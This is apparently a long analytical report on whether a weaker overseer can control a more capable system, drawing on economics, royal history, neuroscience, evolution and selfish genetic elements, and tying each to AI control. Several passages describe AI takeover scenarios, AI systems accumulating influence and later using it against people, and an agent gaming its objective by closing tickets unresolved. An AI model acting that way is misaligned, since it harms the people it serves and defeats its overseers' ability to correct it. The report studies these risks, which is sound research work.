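# Controlling a System More Capable Than Its Overseers: Biological, Political and Computational Cases

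## The question and what would count as an answer

People often depend on systems that outperform them. A patient relies on a surgeon and a government relies on its army, and in both cases the weaker or less informed side tries to keep the stronger one doing what it should. The problem is to explain when such arrangements work, and whether any would still work if the difference in ability became very large. Economists, political scientists, biologists and computer scientists have each studied versions of this problem. It has drawn wider attention because companies are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that already outperform human experts at some tasks and may eventually outperform them at most.

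Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies present AI, gave the pessimistic view at a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Hinton said that nature offers "not many examples" of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton compared human supervision of a far more intelligent AI to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and added that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. Hinton has elsewhere named one exception, a baby's control of its mother. A constitutional state seems to be another, since its voters can dismiss better-informed ministers. Hinton's claim is about how rare such cases are, so it can be checked case by case.

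The economist Robin Hanson took a calmer view in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a reply to Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who gave the 2026 Toronto lectures. Christiano had described how people might gradually lose influence to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. Hanson replied that economists have done a lot of research on what goes wrong when one party acts for another, and have not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI will be radically different carries the burden of argument.

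Hinton was talking about control and Hanson about the losses from delegation, which is partly why both can sound right.

### Overseers, alignment and control

An overseer is the person, group or mechanism whose task is to control a system. Parents, bank inspectors, DNA sequences and checking software can all be overseers. DNA and software have no intentions, so for them "what the overseer intends" is shorthand for the outcome the mechanism tends to preserve. A governance design is the lasting arrangement of rules, incentives, checks and powers through which an overseer acts. A standing rule that two people must sign every cheque counts, but a single order from a manager does not last long enough.

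A system is aligned if it pursues what its overseers intend, and under control if they can correct or stop it whatever it pursues. A patient under anaesthetic has alignment without control, because the surgeon wants the operation to succeed but the patient could do nothing if the surgeon didn't. The reverse holds in a prison, where guards control inmates who would leave if they could. Christiano called the extreme loss of control an AI takeover. In a lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he described AI systems in charge of Earth, with anyone who wanted to stop them as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

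A capability gap is the amount by which a system exceeds its overseer in one ability. Gaps in knowledge, skill, speed and force can occur separately. A car owner faces a knowledge gap at the garage because the mechanic has seen the brake pads and the owner has not. Ten minutes under the car might close it. A skill gap remains even when the overseer has all the information. A beginner watching a grandmaster sees every piece on the board but cannot tell why the winning move wins. The owner of a greyhound off its lead faces a speed gap, because the owner knows what the dog will do when it sees a rabbit but shouts too late. A rider faces a force gap because a horse is many times stronger than its rider.

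Riders mostly control horses. The horse is stronger, but the rider plans better and knows more about bits, fences and training. Hinton's tough adult has all four advantages over the child. A case where the overseer is far behind in one respect but ahead in all the others is therefore weak evidence about whether the child could control the adult.

### What economists know about delegation

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone (the agent) to act for you (the principal) when they know more than you and want something else. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the standard account of its costs in 1976. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, the principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends money on guarantees, and there is still a residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent's decisions differ from those the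 principal would have made.

A builder can profit from knowing the cost of a job when the homeowner does not. For example, a repair is worth 150 to the owner and costs the builder either 60 or 100, with equal chances, and only the builder knows which. If the owner offers 100, the builder always accepts and the owner gains 50. If the owner offers 60, the builder accepts only if the cost is 60, so the owner gains 90 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 45. The owner therefore offers 100, and a builder whose cost is 60 makes a profit of 40, which economists call an agency rent. An owner who knew the cost would offer exactly that amount and gain 70 on average, which is 20 more than the owner gains without knowing it.

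A cleverer builder would earn no more than this, because the rent depends on how much the builder can hide, and the builder can only accept or refuse. Hanson's argument rests on models of this general kind, which typically assume perfectly rational agents ("infinitely smart", in Hanson's words) and still yield modest rents. Hanson's list of what makes delegation harder covers hidden information and actions, noisy outcomes, impatient or risk-averse parties, and agents who are hard to replace or who can easily coordinate with one another, but not intelligence. Hanson thought it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so a principal who gets twice as much done also loses about twice as much and still gains overall.

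The qualifier "all else equal" matters because a more skilled agent usually does work that is harder to judge, which adds to the hidden information on Hanson's own list. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this effect. Its central quantity is a "Measurability Gap" between what AI agents can carry out and what people can afford to check, and in the model the gap widens as computing power and data grow. If that is right, an agent's intelligence may not itself harm the principal, but the hidden information that usually comes with it may.

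### How far the research carries over to AI

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, reviewed this research and consulted several economists to see how much of it applies to AI. They found that its biggest shortcoming was how rarely it models a principal who reasons less well than the agent. An extensive search turned up only two such papers. When economists do model unequal reasoning, they tend to make the principal the stronger party, as when a firm exploits the mistakes of an individual it contracts with. Carlier and Davidson did not describe their search method, so their count is rough. Even so, the scarcity of such papers considerably weakens Hanson's point, because economists cannot have found that smarter agents cause more trouble for weaker principals if almost none of them has looked.

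Most models also assume that the principal, like the homeowner, knows every action the agent could take. Fears about advanced AI often concern actions nobody thought of. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine asked to reverse ocean acidification finds a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A few economists have modelled principals who are unaware of some of the agent's options. In one such model, an employer does not know that a worker can inflate short-term results at the expense of later ones, the worker does so, and the employer suffers. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, and such models cannot show whether real overseers have overlooked something.

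Rents may also be the wrong thing to measure. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that the scenario Hanson attacked needs only ordinary rents. AI systems would earn them task by task, build up influence, and later use it in ways people did not want. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an agent who saves up wages, buys a gun and shoots the employer. Accounts of the agency relationship would not include that harm. People could therefore lose control even if Hanson is right about the loss on every task.

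Carlier and Davidson still saw value in the research. They thought new models could estimate the rents AI agents would extract, which complex tasks would raise and competition among easily copied AI systems would lower. They also warned that results in this field shift with small changes in assumptions. Hanson objected in the comments on their post that people can make that complaint about any theory. Hanson added that real employers are often unaware of what their employees can do, so if models that leave out this unawareness explained real agency problems badly, economists would have had every reason to build better ones. Hanson also said the original claim was about who bears the burden of argument, not that the research was strong evidence against high rents. The objection is a fair reply to the general charge of unrealistic assumptions, but a weaker reply to the shortage of models with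 weak principals, because that is the case in dispute.

Newer work has begun to address this gap. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) notes that classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, and it instead treats both the bias and the capability of an AI system as uncertain. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) lets the two vary together and examines how tightly a designer should cap what the AI may do. If bias falls as capability rises, the designer can safely loosen the cap for more capable systems, because a weak system cannot fake abilities it lacks. If systems of middling capability are the most biased, the best rule applies one cap across a middle range of capability and loosens it only for the most capable systems. But the model assumes a relation between capability and bias, and Hinton's worry is about what that relation will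 be.

Researchers also disagree about pay. Carlier and Davidson thought that an AI system's need for computing power could stand in for a wage without much change to the models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that incentive pay does not influence an AI agent, which causes losses without any conflict of interests. For example, an agent told to resolve customers' tickets quickly may close them unresolved because it optimises the objective as written. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses both principal-agent theory and the law of agency to describe the problems AI agents raise, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on them.

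### Child kings and their regents

In the homeowner example, every contract is enforceable. Most principal-agent models make the same assumption, and Carlier and Davidson accept that it fails if institutions are too weak to punish the agent. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong had already made this point against Hanson, using Hanson's own example. Hanson had imagined a twelve-year-old king or queen looking for people to manage the kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse on average with smarter candidates. Armstrong (2019) answered with real child kings in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. Richard III, the appointed protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him.

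Armstrong picked these examples because they ended badly, and adult kings fell to their advisers too. As a reader of the post pointed out, we would need to know whether child rulers lost their thrones more often than adults, and Armstrong gave no rates. The argument about enforcement is stronger. Economists mostly study settings where courts, rivals and police protect the principal, and losses in those settings are modest partly because of that protection.

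Better data exist on the related question of how a state fares under a less able ruler. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) assembled records on 339 European monarchs from 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. Thrones were inherited, and royal families intermarried for centuries without knowing the harm it did, so inbreeding caused nearly random variation in rulers' mental ability. An increase of one standard deviation in ability expanded a state's territory by 16 percent and its urban population by 14 percent. Where parliaments constrained the monarch, ability made almost no difference.

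A less able monarch with the same ministers faces a wider gap in ability, so the result counts somewhat against the idea that such gaps are harmless. The evidence is indirect because monarchs made many decisions themselves, and a foolish war can ruin a kingdom even when all its ministers are loyal. The parliaments protected the state from weak rulers by taking away some of the rulers' power, so they don't show a weak overseer keeping control of strong subordinates.

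Hanson remarked that people should compare strange futures with strange episodes in the past. This prompted Carlier and Davidson to suggest looking outside economics, at kings killed by their protectors and leaders assassinated by their guards.

### What an overseer needs

Such varied cases need a description of control that fits all of them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. This is broader than control as defined above, because it concerns getting what one wants and does not require power over any particular system. The paper's four requirements are also useful for the narrower sense.

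The controller must be able to set goals and change them when they fail. It needs a working control loop, in which it repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. It also needs enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs the plan, a requirement that goes back to the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Any subsystems with their own goals must have ones that fit well enough with those of the whole system.

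Chin and colleagues illustrate capacity with a thermostat. A heater too weak for a blizzard cannot keep a room warm, and neither can a powerful heater whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Capacity therefore requires both force and speed, and more of one does not make up for too little of the other. They illustrate alignment with a delivery company, which cannot steer each truck and so relies on routes, schedules and bonuses. A driver's goals need to agree with the company's only where the two affect each other, so a driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't matter to the company if the practice happens after work.

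The four capability gaps interfere with this arrangement in different ways. A knowledge gap prevents the overseer from sensing what it needs to know, a skill gap leads to bad decisions even when the overseer has the facts, a speed gap makes the intervention late, and a force gap makes it ineffective. Overseers can try to compensate by restricting the system, but Chin and colleagues describe a common trade-off between alignment and variety, the range of responses open to a system. Rules that keep a subsystem in line usually also narrow what it can do. For example, a delivery company that dictated every turn would keep its drivers compliant but deliver parcels late.

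They also argue that control is never absolute, because any loop can fail and no system can counter every disturbance. A shepherd controls a flock without controlling each sheep. A fair standard for success therefore has to allow some failures.

### The test for a solution

No field has an agreed test for whether a weaker party has solved the problem of controlling a stronger one, so the standard used here is a stipulation, and other choices would be defensible. A case counts as a solution if it meets four conditions.

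The system must be better than its overseer at the abilities it would need to escape. A pocket calculator is better than its owner at arithmetic, but it does not qualify because arithmetic would not help it escape.

The overseer may depend on allies as strong as the system only if it controls them. Hinton's five-year-old could manage the tough adult by calling the police, but the police are also tough adults, and someone would have to control them. This condition is the most contestable one, since human institutions commonly work by having strong parties watch one another. A reader who drops it will find many more solutions in history.

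Control must also last as the capability gap widens. A latch that keeps a toddler out of the medicine cupboard will stop working in a few years, when the child is taller and more dexterous.

Failures must also be rare enough for the stakes. A shop can tolerate regular theft, but where one failure would be irreversible, small risks add up. If the chance of failure is p in each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one failure in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At one percent a year, the chance over a century is 63 percent. To keep the risk over a century to one percent, the yearly chance would have to be about one in ten thousand.

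## Genes and the brains they build

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. It has no foresight, so a trait spreads if it helped its carriers where they lived, whether or not it will help their grandchildren. Yet over several hundred million years it has produced brains that can plan. A person can save for retirement, or decide at twenty never to have children.

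In this case the genome, the DNA an animal inherits, is the overseer and the brain is the system. Inclusive genetic fitness stands in for the overseer's intention. It is roughly the number of copies of an individual's genes that reach later generations through its own offspring and those of its relatives. The brain far exceeds the genome in knowledge, skill and speed. A genome contains no information about the town where its carrier will grow up. A brain can change an animal's behaviour within a second, while selection changes genomes only from one generation to the next.

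The genome's advantage is that it directs the construction of the brain, so it largely determines what an animal finds pleasant, painful or frightening, and which hormones and reward signals will train it. The genome cannot revise this design when the brain does something unexpected. Some drives do change in strength during life, and *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) lists puberty, body fat and social dominance among the triggers. But these changes follow rules that evolved long before the animal's birth.

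### How a brainstem trains a cortex

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a model of how genes steer a brain that learns far more than they encode. It divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem is mainly the cortex, along with the striatum, hippocampus, cerebellum and some other regions, and makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. Its outputs are useless until it learns. The steering subsystem is the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain innate reactions and drives. It produces some behaviour directly and sends signals that train the learning subsystem. In this model, humans and squirrels have roughly similar learning machinery but behave differently, largely because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards things like social status.

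Genes cannot tie a reaction to anything the cortex will learn later. Mice, for example, run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which usually means a bird of prey. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise birds, but because experience determines which neurons do this, the genome cannot specify a connection to them. Byrnes argues that this is why the brainstem has its own cruder visual system, the superior colliculus, which detects the shape through fixed wiring.

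Hunger is one example of this training. Circuits in the hypothalamus monitor the body's energy stores, partly through hormones in the blood. When a hungry child eats cake for the first time, signals from the tongue travel both to the cortex and to a taste centre in the brainstem, which recognises sweetness without any learning. Because the child is hungry and the food is sweet, the steering subsystem sends a strong reward signal, which dopamine helps to carry. The signal strengthens whatever activity in the learning subsystem led up to that bite. After repetition, the learning subsystem predicts the reward from the sight of a cake, then from the word, then from the street where the bakery is, and the child starts asking to walk home that way. If the next cake is stale, the reward falls short of the prediction and the learning subsystem lowers its estimate.

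The brainstem responds to sugar on the tongue without representing cakes, streets or bakeries, and the cortex works out how to get more sugar. Similarly, an employer who knows nothing about selling can pay a salesperson by commission.

Neuroscience best supports this model's claim that particular drives depend on particular cells in the steering subsystem. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating specific groups of cells made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous, and cases in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus caused despair, shame or extreme generosity in human patients. They also cite recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort its neurons into thousands of types. The cortex contains a great many neurons but mostly repeats the same types, while deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. One would expect this pattern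 if the genome had to specify hundreds of separate reactions in the deep regions and a few general learning methods in the cortex.

Other explanations of the pattern are possible, and Chen and Macosko are not independent of Byrnes, whom they credit with inspiring the concept and helping with the writing. Researchers also disagree about how far the brain resembles reinforcement learning, the AI technique in which a program learns from rewards. *We need a field of reward function design* (Byrnes, 2025) summarises objections from the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh, including that the word "reward" suggests something in the environment, whereas the brain computes its signals internally. Byrnes thinks much of this dispute is about how broadly to define the term. The comparison with other overseers needs only the weaker claim that genes steer learning through a limited set of innate signals, which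 does not depend on that definition.

### Contraception and falling birth rates

For most of human history, people who desired sex and felt tenderness towards infants tended to have children and look after them. Selection could therefore favour those feelings without producing any desire to spread genes. It could hardly have produced that desire anyway, because nobody knew genes existed.

Contraception separates sex from reproduction. The circuits that make sex rewarding respond to touch, arousal and affection, all of which remain possible after a vasectomy. This is a specification gap, a difference between what a check tests and what the overseer wants. Here the check tests for certain sensations, while the genes want, in the shorthand sense, copies of themselves. The gap had always existed, but it had little effect on reproduction until people understood reproduction well enough to prevent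 it.

Drives can also fail without any cleverness from the animal. Chen and Macosko describe caribou that time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants come up earlier, but the caribou still arrive at the old time. Contraception is a better example of a capability gap undoing control, because people invented it deliberately to have sex without conceiving, whereas the caribou's environment changed around them.

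Women worldwide had almost five children on average in 1950 (Ritchie, 2026, *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level*). The United Nations projects an average of 2.23 for 2026 (cited in Visic, *Fertility Rate by Country, 2026*), just above the 2.1 that would keep a population stable in the long run. Of 194 countries, 104 are below 2.1. South Korea has the lowest rate, at 0.76. If that rate persisted, 100 South Korean women would have about 37 daughters, who would in turn have about 14 daughters.

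Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick conclude in an August 2026 study, covered in bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, that global fertility is probably already below replacement. They put the replacement rate closer to 2.20 because more children die in poor countries. In the UN's central projection, fertility doesn't fall below replacement for another two decades. The UN expects a global rate of 1.8 by 2100, and Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) notes that rates which fall to 1.5 or less tend to stay low.

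These figures measure the failure of genetic control only indirectly, since parents also have fewer children because fewer die young and because schooling and housing cost more. Better evidence comes from what people do when reproduction demands little of them. *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the website of a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that sperm banks have to pay their donors. A man who cared mainly about spreading his genes would be willing to pay to donate.

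Human behavior still serves genes in many ways. People eat when they are hungry and pull their hands out of fires. Most adults still have children, and nearly all parents feed them. Ninety countries remain at or above replacement fertility, although the Pew Research Center notes that Africa is the only world region still above it and that the UN expects Africa's rate to halve, from 4.0 to 2.0, by 2100. The human population exceeds eight billion, an extraordinary number for a large ape. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* argues that humanity is doing "astonishingly well" by the standard of natural selection, and may do better still if it spreads beyond Earth. One reader replied that selecting for fitness still did not produce creatures that reliably pursue fitness. Both points can be true. So far, technology has helped genes more by keeping people alive than it has hurt them by preventing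 births, but nothing in the brain guarantees that this will continue.

Natural selection still acts on people. Where contraception is common, wanting sex is no longer enough to produce children, so any inherited tendency to want children for their own sake should spread. But this correction would take many generations, and in the meantime people can invent other ways to satisfy their desires without passing on their genes.

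### The argument from evolution to AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that warns against building superhuman AI, applies this history to AI in *The Problem* (2025). MIRI argues that natural selection had a single, simple target, inclusive genetic fitness, but produced brains that pursue many other things that were only loosely correlated with it. For example, a liking for sweet and fatty flavours was a good guide to nutrition until people could make junk food. Like natural selection, AI training adjusts a system step by step until its behaviour scores well, and it tends to find simple solutions that are just good enough. MIRI therefore expects AI systems to acquire substitutes for the goals in their training, and these substitutes to diverge from the goals as the systems become more intelligent. It concedes that AI training is much less random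 than natural selection.

*Thou Art Godshatter* made the argument earlier, with birth control as its example. It described hypothetical creatures that cared only about genetic fitness and so would not bother with sex that could not lead to a child.

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* distinguishes two claims that are easily confused. The first is that people regularly give up genetic fitness for other things they value, as contraception and sperm banks show. The second is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. This second claim depends on how far the AI's substitutes for goodness would drift from it. Yudkowsky and Soares's website supports the pessimistic answer with a thought experiment in which a treatment makes a child immune to disease by replacing all the DNA in the child's cells with other molecules. The website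 predicts that most parents would eventually accept the treatment, which would leave their genes with no descendants. The prediction is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it.

### What a developer can do that genes cannot

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two AI researchers, reject the analogy between evolution and AI training. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about one percent. Pope explained the differences most fully in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (Pope, 2023). On a conservative estimate of two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates over twenty years. Selection then makes one small change to the mix of genes in the population, and death erases most of what the brain had learned. Nothing in this process inspects or corrects the brain's values along the way.

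Developers can, at least in principle, choose both the examples an AI model learns from and the reward for each output. Most train the model by gradient descent, in which software calculates how a small change to each connection in the network would affect the error, then adjusts all the connections to reduce it. Belrose describes this as "directly updating the AI's neural circuitry". A genome would have to rewire a child's cortex after every mistake to have the same power.

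Pope also disputes what the example of contraception shows. Each brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so ancestral and modern humans are separate "training runs", and a difference between them is weak evidence of how one trained system will act in a new setting. No ancestral human ever used a condom, so contraception does not show humans trained in the ancestral environment failing in the modern one, as people often describe it. Pope compares evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps, from which other car makers can learn only not to do the same.

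Because of the difference in editing power, we cannot use the failure of genetic control to estimate how often AI training will fail. The example still shows that optimising for a result need not create a desire for that result, since selection acted on reproduction for hundreds of millions of years and produced an intelligent animal that does not aim at it.

A developer's advantage also depends on being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Gradient descent moves a network towards whatever scores well, so if people give high marks to answers that are convincing but wrong, it will make the model more convincing. MIRI argues that training on human ratings breaks down once people can no longer follow the solutions they are rating. Access to every connection also doesn't show what the connections do. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* calls this a huge gap and says that slow progress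 in interpreting networks undermines the hope that access offers. Pope and Belrose reply that gradient descent works whether or not anyone understands the result, which is true but helps only while the scores are accurate.

Much of Pope and Belrose's evidence came from language models that stopped learning once training ended. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, expects powerful future AI to keep learning during use, as brains do, so a system could change after its developers had tested it. Belrose answered that developers can include such learning in their experiments and observe the results. Byrnes's version of the evolution story, retold in *A lens on the sharp left turn*, has an intelligent designer called Ev who sets up the first humans and then leaves for 100,000 years. A developer who released a system that kept learning, and then rarely checked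 it, would be in much the same position as Ev.

They also disagree about what human upbringing shows. According to *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* (Bowkis, 2025), Pope and Belrose's central claim is that society aligns people remarkably well with crude tools, so developers with better tools should do better still. Byrnes attributes adults' decency mostly to innate drives such as compassion, and says nobody yet knows how those drives work. Bowkis replies to Pope and Belrose that many people still abandon shared values when the incentive is large enough, as when politicians take bribes, and that even a small failure rate matters if the system is dangerous enough.

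*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding as a fairer comparison. Breeders could see how each dog behaved and choose which ones would reproduce, which is closer to what a developer does, and most dogs are friendly to people. However, dogs did not become cleverer than their breeders, so the example shows that selection can instil good behaviour but not that the behaviour would survive a large capability gap.

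### A baby and its mother

Hinton draws a lesson for AI from the one exception he named, a baby's control of its mother. According to Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026), Hinton thinks people will not keep control of smarter machines by outthinking them, and should instead make the machines "care about us more than they care about themselves". Hinton has called this giving AI "maternal instincts".

The baby cries, and most adults find the sound hard to ignore. Its suckling makes the mother's brain release prolactin and oxytocin, hormones that make her breasts produce and eject milk. After a month or two, it smiles at faces. These simple behaviors don't require the baby to know anything about its mother, who exceeds it in all four kinds of capability.

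An infant's cry works because natural selection has already prepared its mother's brain to respond. Mothers who responded to their infants left more surviving children than mothers who did not, and the genes behind that response spread. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid newborn pups, but researchers can make them start caring for pups much sooner by giving them the hormones of late pregnancy. The same cry would not make a crocodile care for the infant, though it might attract the crocodile.

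In this report's terms, a baby relies mostly on its mother's alignment and has very little control over her. It can get her attention, but it could not stop her from leaving if she did not care about it. The baby also did not instil her care, which evolved over an enormous number of generations in which infants with indifferent mothers died.

Even this alignment is partial, as the biologist Robert Trivers explained in his 1974 theory of parent-offspring conflict. A mother shares half her genes with each of her children, so selection favours her giving more to one child only while the benefit to that child exceeds the harm to her other children. A child is fully related to itself but shares only half its genes with a full sibling, so selection favours its demanding more until the benefit falls below half the harm. Mother and child are in conflict when the benefit lies between those two points.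 Suppose another month of breastfeeding would raise a baby's chance of survival by three percentage points and lower a future sibling's by four. Selection then favours a mother who stops, because three is less than four, and a baby who protests, because three is more than half of four. If the future child would be a half-sibling, who shares a quarter of the baby's genes, selection favours protesting for any benefit above one point, so the range of conflict is wider.

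Trivers noted that a small and inexperienced offspring cannot win by force, so it should use psychological tactics, such as appearing hungrier than it is. Selection should in turn favour mothers who discount such signals. The conflict may begin before birth. The placenta releases hormones that make the mother's body less responsive to insulin, which keeps more sugar in her blood for the fetus, and her body produces more insulin to compensate. The biologist David Haig has interpreted this as a contest between mother and fetus. Mothers ultimately decide how much care to give. They wean babies who object, and in many societies some parents have abandoned or killed newborns, especially when food was short or the mother had no support.

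In Hinton's favour, modern mothers know far more than their ancestors did, while babies are no cleverer, yet mothers mostly use the extra knowledge to help their children, for example by having them vaccinated. Care for an existing child has survived this widening gap much better than the drives that lead to conception. This is probably the best evidence in biology that a stronger party's concern for a weaker one can last as the stronger one gains ability. But the people who would have to build such concern into an AI do not know how the brain produces it, and they could not tolerate the losses through which it evolved.

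Some parasites control their hosts' behaviour. A fungus of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws onto it, then kills the ant and releases spores from above. The jewel wasp stings a cockroach in the brain, which leaves it able to walk but unwilling to start, and leads it by an antenna to a burrow where the wasp's larva will eat it. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma*, which reproduces in the intestines of cats, can reduce a rat's fear of them, although the size of the effect varies between studies. In each case the parasite alters one or a few behaviours, by methods that evolved for a narrow range of hosts. This control also tends to leave the host unfit for anything else. A stung cockroach no longer forages or escapes, so an overseer that needed the host's abilities would gain little from controlling it this way.

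## How bodies suppress selfish genes and cancer

A parasite can ruin its host and still leave offspring, because its spores or larvae find other hosts. Most of the genes and cells in an animal cannot spread this way. A gene in a mouse reaches the next generation only in that mouse's sperm or eggs, and a liver cell dies with the body whatever it does. Genes therefore usually spread by helping the animal to reproduce.

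Some parts of an animal still multiply at the expense of the rest, and animals have evolved ways to suppress them. With selfish genes, the system to be controlled is one stretch of DNA and the overseers are all the other genes. With cancer, the system is a line of dividing cells and the overseer is the body's inherited defences.

### Fair inheritance and the mouse t haplotype

Most animals have paired chromosomes, one from each parent. Every sperm or egg normally receives one chromosome from each pair at random, so each chromosome has a 50 percent chance of reaching a given offspring. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) notes that biologists sometimes call this process "fair". A gene cannot gain by competing with its partner on the other chromosome, so it spreads mainly if it helps the animal have more young.

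A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that spreads itself at the expense of the rest of the genome. The best-known example in mammals is the t haplotype of the house mouse, a block of genes covering about a third of chromosome 17. Four inverted stretches of DNA prevent it from exchanging pieces with the normal version, so its genes stay together. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of t sperm and normal sperm, but the t block works like a poison with its own antidote, damaging the tails of only the normal sperm. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, up to 99 percent of such a male's offspring inherit the t. In laboratory crosses reported in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, 89.7 percent of 175 offspring inherited the t when carrier males mated with normal females. When carrier females mated with normal males, 51.8 percent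 of 203 offspring inherited it, which is consistent with fair inheritance.

Suppose carrier males pass on the t 90 percent of the time and carrier females 50 percent, an average of 70 percent. While the t is rare, its carriers nearly always mate with normal mice. If each carrier has two surviving offspring, an average of 1.4 of them inherit the t, compared with 1 under fair inheritance. The t so becomes 40 percent more common each generation, even though it doesn't help any mouse.

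Embryos with two copies of the t usually die. When two carriers mate, 45 percent of their embryos inherit the t from both parents, compared with 25 percent under fair inheritance. Genes on other chromosomes are lost with the dead embryos, and they gain nothing from the t's success because their own chance of reaching an offspring does not depend on which version of chromosome 17 it gets. A gene on another chromosome that restored fair inheritance would reduce these losses, so it would tend to spread.

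The biologist Egbert Leigh generalised this point in 1971. A selfish element harms most of the other genes in the animal, and they far outnumber it. Leigh described them as a "parliament of genes" with a common interest in suppressing it. Genes don't literally have interests, but *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (Ågren and Patten, 2022) defends such language as a way of finding hypotheses, provided that researchers then check them with mathematical models.

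### Why harmful elements provoke faster suppression

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled genetic elements that spread by pushing a trait away from the value that is best for the animal. In some fruit flies, for example, the trait is the sex ratio. An X chromosome kills the sperm that carry a Y, so the male has mostly daughters, and the X spreads because every daughter inherits it.

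In the model, a carrier passes the element to a proportion (1 + b)/2 of its offspring, where b is zero under fair inheritance and one if every offspring inherits it. The distorted trait also reduces the carrier's number of offspring by a fraction c. A rare element spreads if b(1 − c) is greater than c, so that it gains more offspring through unfair inheritance than it loses through harm to the carrier. If b is 0.6 and c is 0.1, the gain is 0.54 and the loss is 0.1, so the element spreads easily.

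A mutation elsewhere in the genome may then produce a suppressor, a gene that silences the element but reduces the animal's offspring by a fraction s. The suppressor spreads if s is less than c, the fraction lost to the element. Suppose s is 1 percent and every animal carries the element. If c is 10 percent, animals with the suppressor leave 99 offspring for every 90 left by the others, and the suppressor becomes 10 percent more common each generation while it is rare. If c is 30 percent, the ratio is 99 to 70 and the increase is 41 percent. If c is half a percent, the suppressor doesn't spread, but the element also does little harm. The model's first result is therefore that more harmful elements are more likely to provoke suppression, and usually do so faster. Once the suppressor is common, the element loses its advantage and disappears.

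The second result is that a selfish element that starts out too weak to provoke suppression tends to evolve into one strong enough to do so. A mutant that distorts the trait more strongly usually passes to more offspring, so it replaces the milder form until the harm to the animal outweighs the gain.

Third, the majority of genes usually prevails. Scott and West use Leigh's word "cabal" for all the genes that would gain from the same distortion. If new elements and new suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, and the cabal is a fraction θ of the genome, the average distortion over evolutionary time is θ/(1 − θ) times what one unsuppressed element would cause. In women, the genes that would gain from having more daughters make up about 4 percent of the genome, so the average distortion is about 4 percent of that level. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate doesn't change the average,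 because it increases elements and suppressors in the same proportion.

Fruit flies support the model fairly well. In most species with a sperm-killing X chromosome, researchers have found suppressors on other chromosomes. In *Drosophila simulans*, populations with stronger distortion also have stronger suppression. One suppressor in this species, *Nmy*, destroys the RNA copies of a sex-ratio distorter before the cell can make protein from them, which probably burdens the fly very little. When researchers cross fly species, some hybrids inherit a distorter without its suppressor and produce offspring with a skewed sex ratio not seen in either parent species. Most of this evidence concerns the sex ratio, where distortion is easy to detect.

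### Where suppression fails

The t haplotype falls outside this model because it spreads by disabling rival sperm rather than by changing a trait of the mouse. It has survived despite other genes that act against it. It is probably 1.5 to 2 million years old, and according to *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2 act oppositely*, about 10 percent of wild mice carry it. The deaths of embryos with two copies help keep it from spreading through the whole population.

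Scott and West also leave out transposable elements, sequences that move or copy themselves to new places in the genome. Ågren and Clark report that these make up 30 to 80 percent of the genomes of many animals and plants. Cells silence many of them, but new insertions can disrupt working genes, and researchers have linked such insertions to haemophilia and cancer in people. About 15 percent of species whose cells have a nucleus also have B chromosomes, extra chromosomes that the organism does not need. In one grasshopper species, B chromosomes are associated with lower egg production.

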